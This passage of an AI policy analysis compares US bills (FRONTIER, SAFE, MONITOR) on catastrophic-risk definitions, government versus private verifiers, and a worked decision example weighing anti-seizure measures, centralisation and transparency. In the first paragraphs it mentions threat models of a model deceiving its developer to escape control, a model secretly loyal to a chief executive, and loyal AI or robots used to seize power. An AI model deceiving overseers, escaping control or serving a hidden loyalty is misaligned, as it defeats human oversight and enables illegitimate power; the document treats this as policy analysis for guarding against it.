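Most of the provisions deal with dangerous models and address plots only indirectly. The definitions in the July FRONTIER Act could have left a plot uncovered. The act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chief executive who gradually filled government agencies with loyal AI might hurt nobody. Companies would have had to report a model that deceived its developer to escape control, but that rule might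 not have covered a model that was secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive and deceived everybody else. The definition of catastrophic risk also excluded lawful federal activity, so it offered little protection against a president who acted within the law. Hashim and colleagues reported that the November revision added a category for risks from AI that improves itself. This addition is mainly a response to the race.

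SAFE goes furthest against drift. Hashim and colleagues think its limits on growth and its oversight requirements would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, each company would have a reason to get as much done as possible before July 2028. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but they are better suited to stopping a particular model than to slowing a race.

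The bills also differ over who should inspect the companies. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. The July FRONTIER text would have required each of the largest developers to hire one, which would have given the verifier a reason to keep its client happy. To guard against this, the bill would have required a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether the organisations were independent of the industry. Schiff argued in September for truly independent monitors within the companies and said that legislation was needed to require them of every company, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

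SAFE would use government evaluators instead. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five companies at the frontier, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. There is some reason for doubt, because the government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has worked through voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact", according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. A legal right of entry would make the evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

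Government evaluators are a sensible answer to a plot by a company, but they would not be independent of the president, who could pressure or replace them. Torges attributes most of the risk of extreme concentration of power to routes that involve a head of government. Private verifiers are harder for a president to control but easier for a company to influence. A government worried about plots by either could use both government evaluators and private verifiers, and let each group report directly to Congress.

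The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, did not wait for Congress before telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licences would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. A statute can be slower and clumsier than a White House order, but it can spell out the grounds for refusing a model, and a company can then ask a court whether officials followed them.

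### Choosing before the cause is clear

In an invented example, a government can adopt only one of three policies and doesn't know whether drift or an agenda is the cause. The chance of drift is *p*, and the chance of an agenda is 1 − *p*. Anti-seizure measures cut the expected harm by 60 per cent under an agenda and by 10 per cent under drift. Centralisation cuts it by 50 per cent under drift but raises it by 20 per cent under an agenda. Transparency cuts it by 35 per cent in both cases.

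The average reduction in harm, in per cent, is then:

- anti-seizure measures: 60(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 60 − 50*p*
- centralisation: 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 20
- transparency: 35

| Chance of drift (*p*) | Anti-seizure measures | Centralisation | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **50%** | −6% | 35% |
| 0.5 | **35%** | 15% | **35%** |
| 0.6 | 30% | 22% | **35%** |
| 0.8 | 20% | **36%** | 35% |
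| 0.9 | 15% | **43%** | 35% |

Anti-seizure measures and transparency are equally good when 60 − 50*p* = 35, which gives *p* = 0.5. Centralisation equals transparency when 70*p* − 20 = 35, which gives *p* = 55/70, or about 0.79. Transparency is therefore the best choice between those two values, though never for a government that knows the cause. A government that thinks drift is somewhat more likely than an agenda should choose transparency over centralisation, which works best against drift but does badly if the cause is an agenda.

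This result depends on how well transparency works. If transparency were not an option, the government would do worst at *p* = 2/3, where the other two policies each cut harm by about 27 per cent. If transparency cut harm by less than that, perhaps because nobody acted on the reports, it would not be the best choice at any value of *p*.

The example also treats the two kinds of harm as equally bad. Suppose an agenda would do twice as much damage as drift, perhaps because a dictator with loyal AI would be harder to remove than an unplanned oligarchy. Anti-seizure measures would then be best until *p* reached about 0.67, and centralisation would not overtake transparency until *p* reached 0.88. People who agree about the likely cause can still disagree about policy because they weigh the harms differently.

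At *p* = 0.6, a government that knew the cause for certain would choose centralisation 60 per cent of the time and anti-seizure measures the other 40 per cent, raising the average reduction from 35 to 54 per cent. Transparency might partly reveal the cause, since records of who used which models, and for what, are evidence of what those users intended. A government that starts with transparency can add other measures as it learns more. If it starts by merging its AI companies, it may discover an agenda only when nobody outside the project is left to oppose it.

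Governments can combine policies, and real cases often involve both competitive drift and a deliberate agenda. If a plot would succeed only because competition had rushed robots loyal to the plotters into the army, either slowing deployment or auditing the robots might prevent it. A government could then choose whichever it could do sooner.
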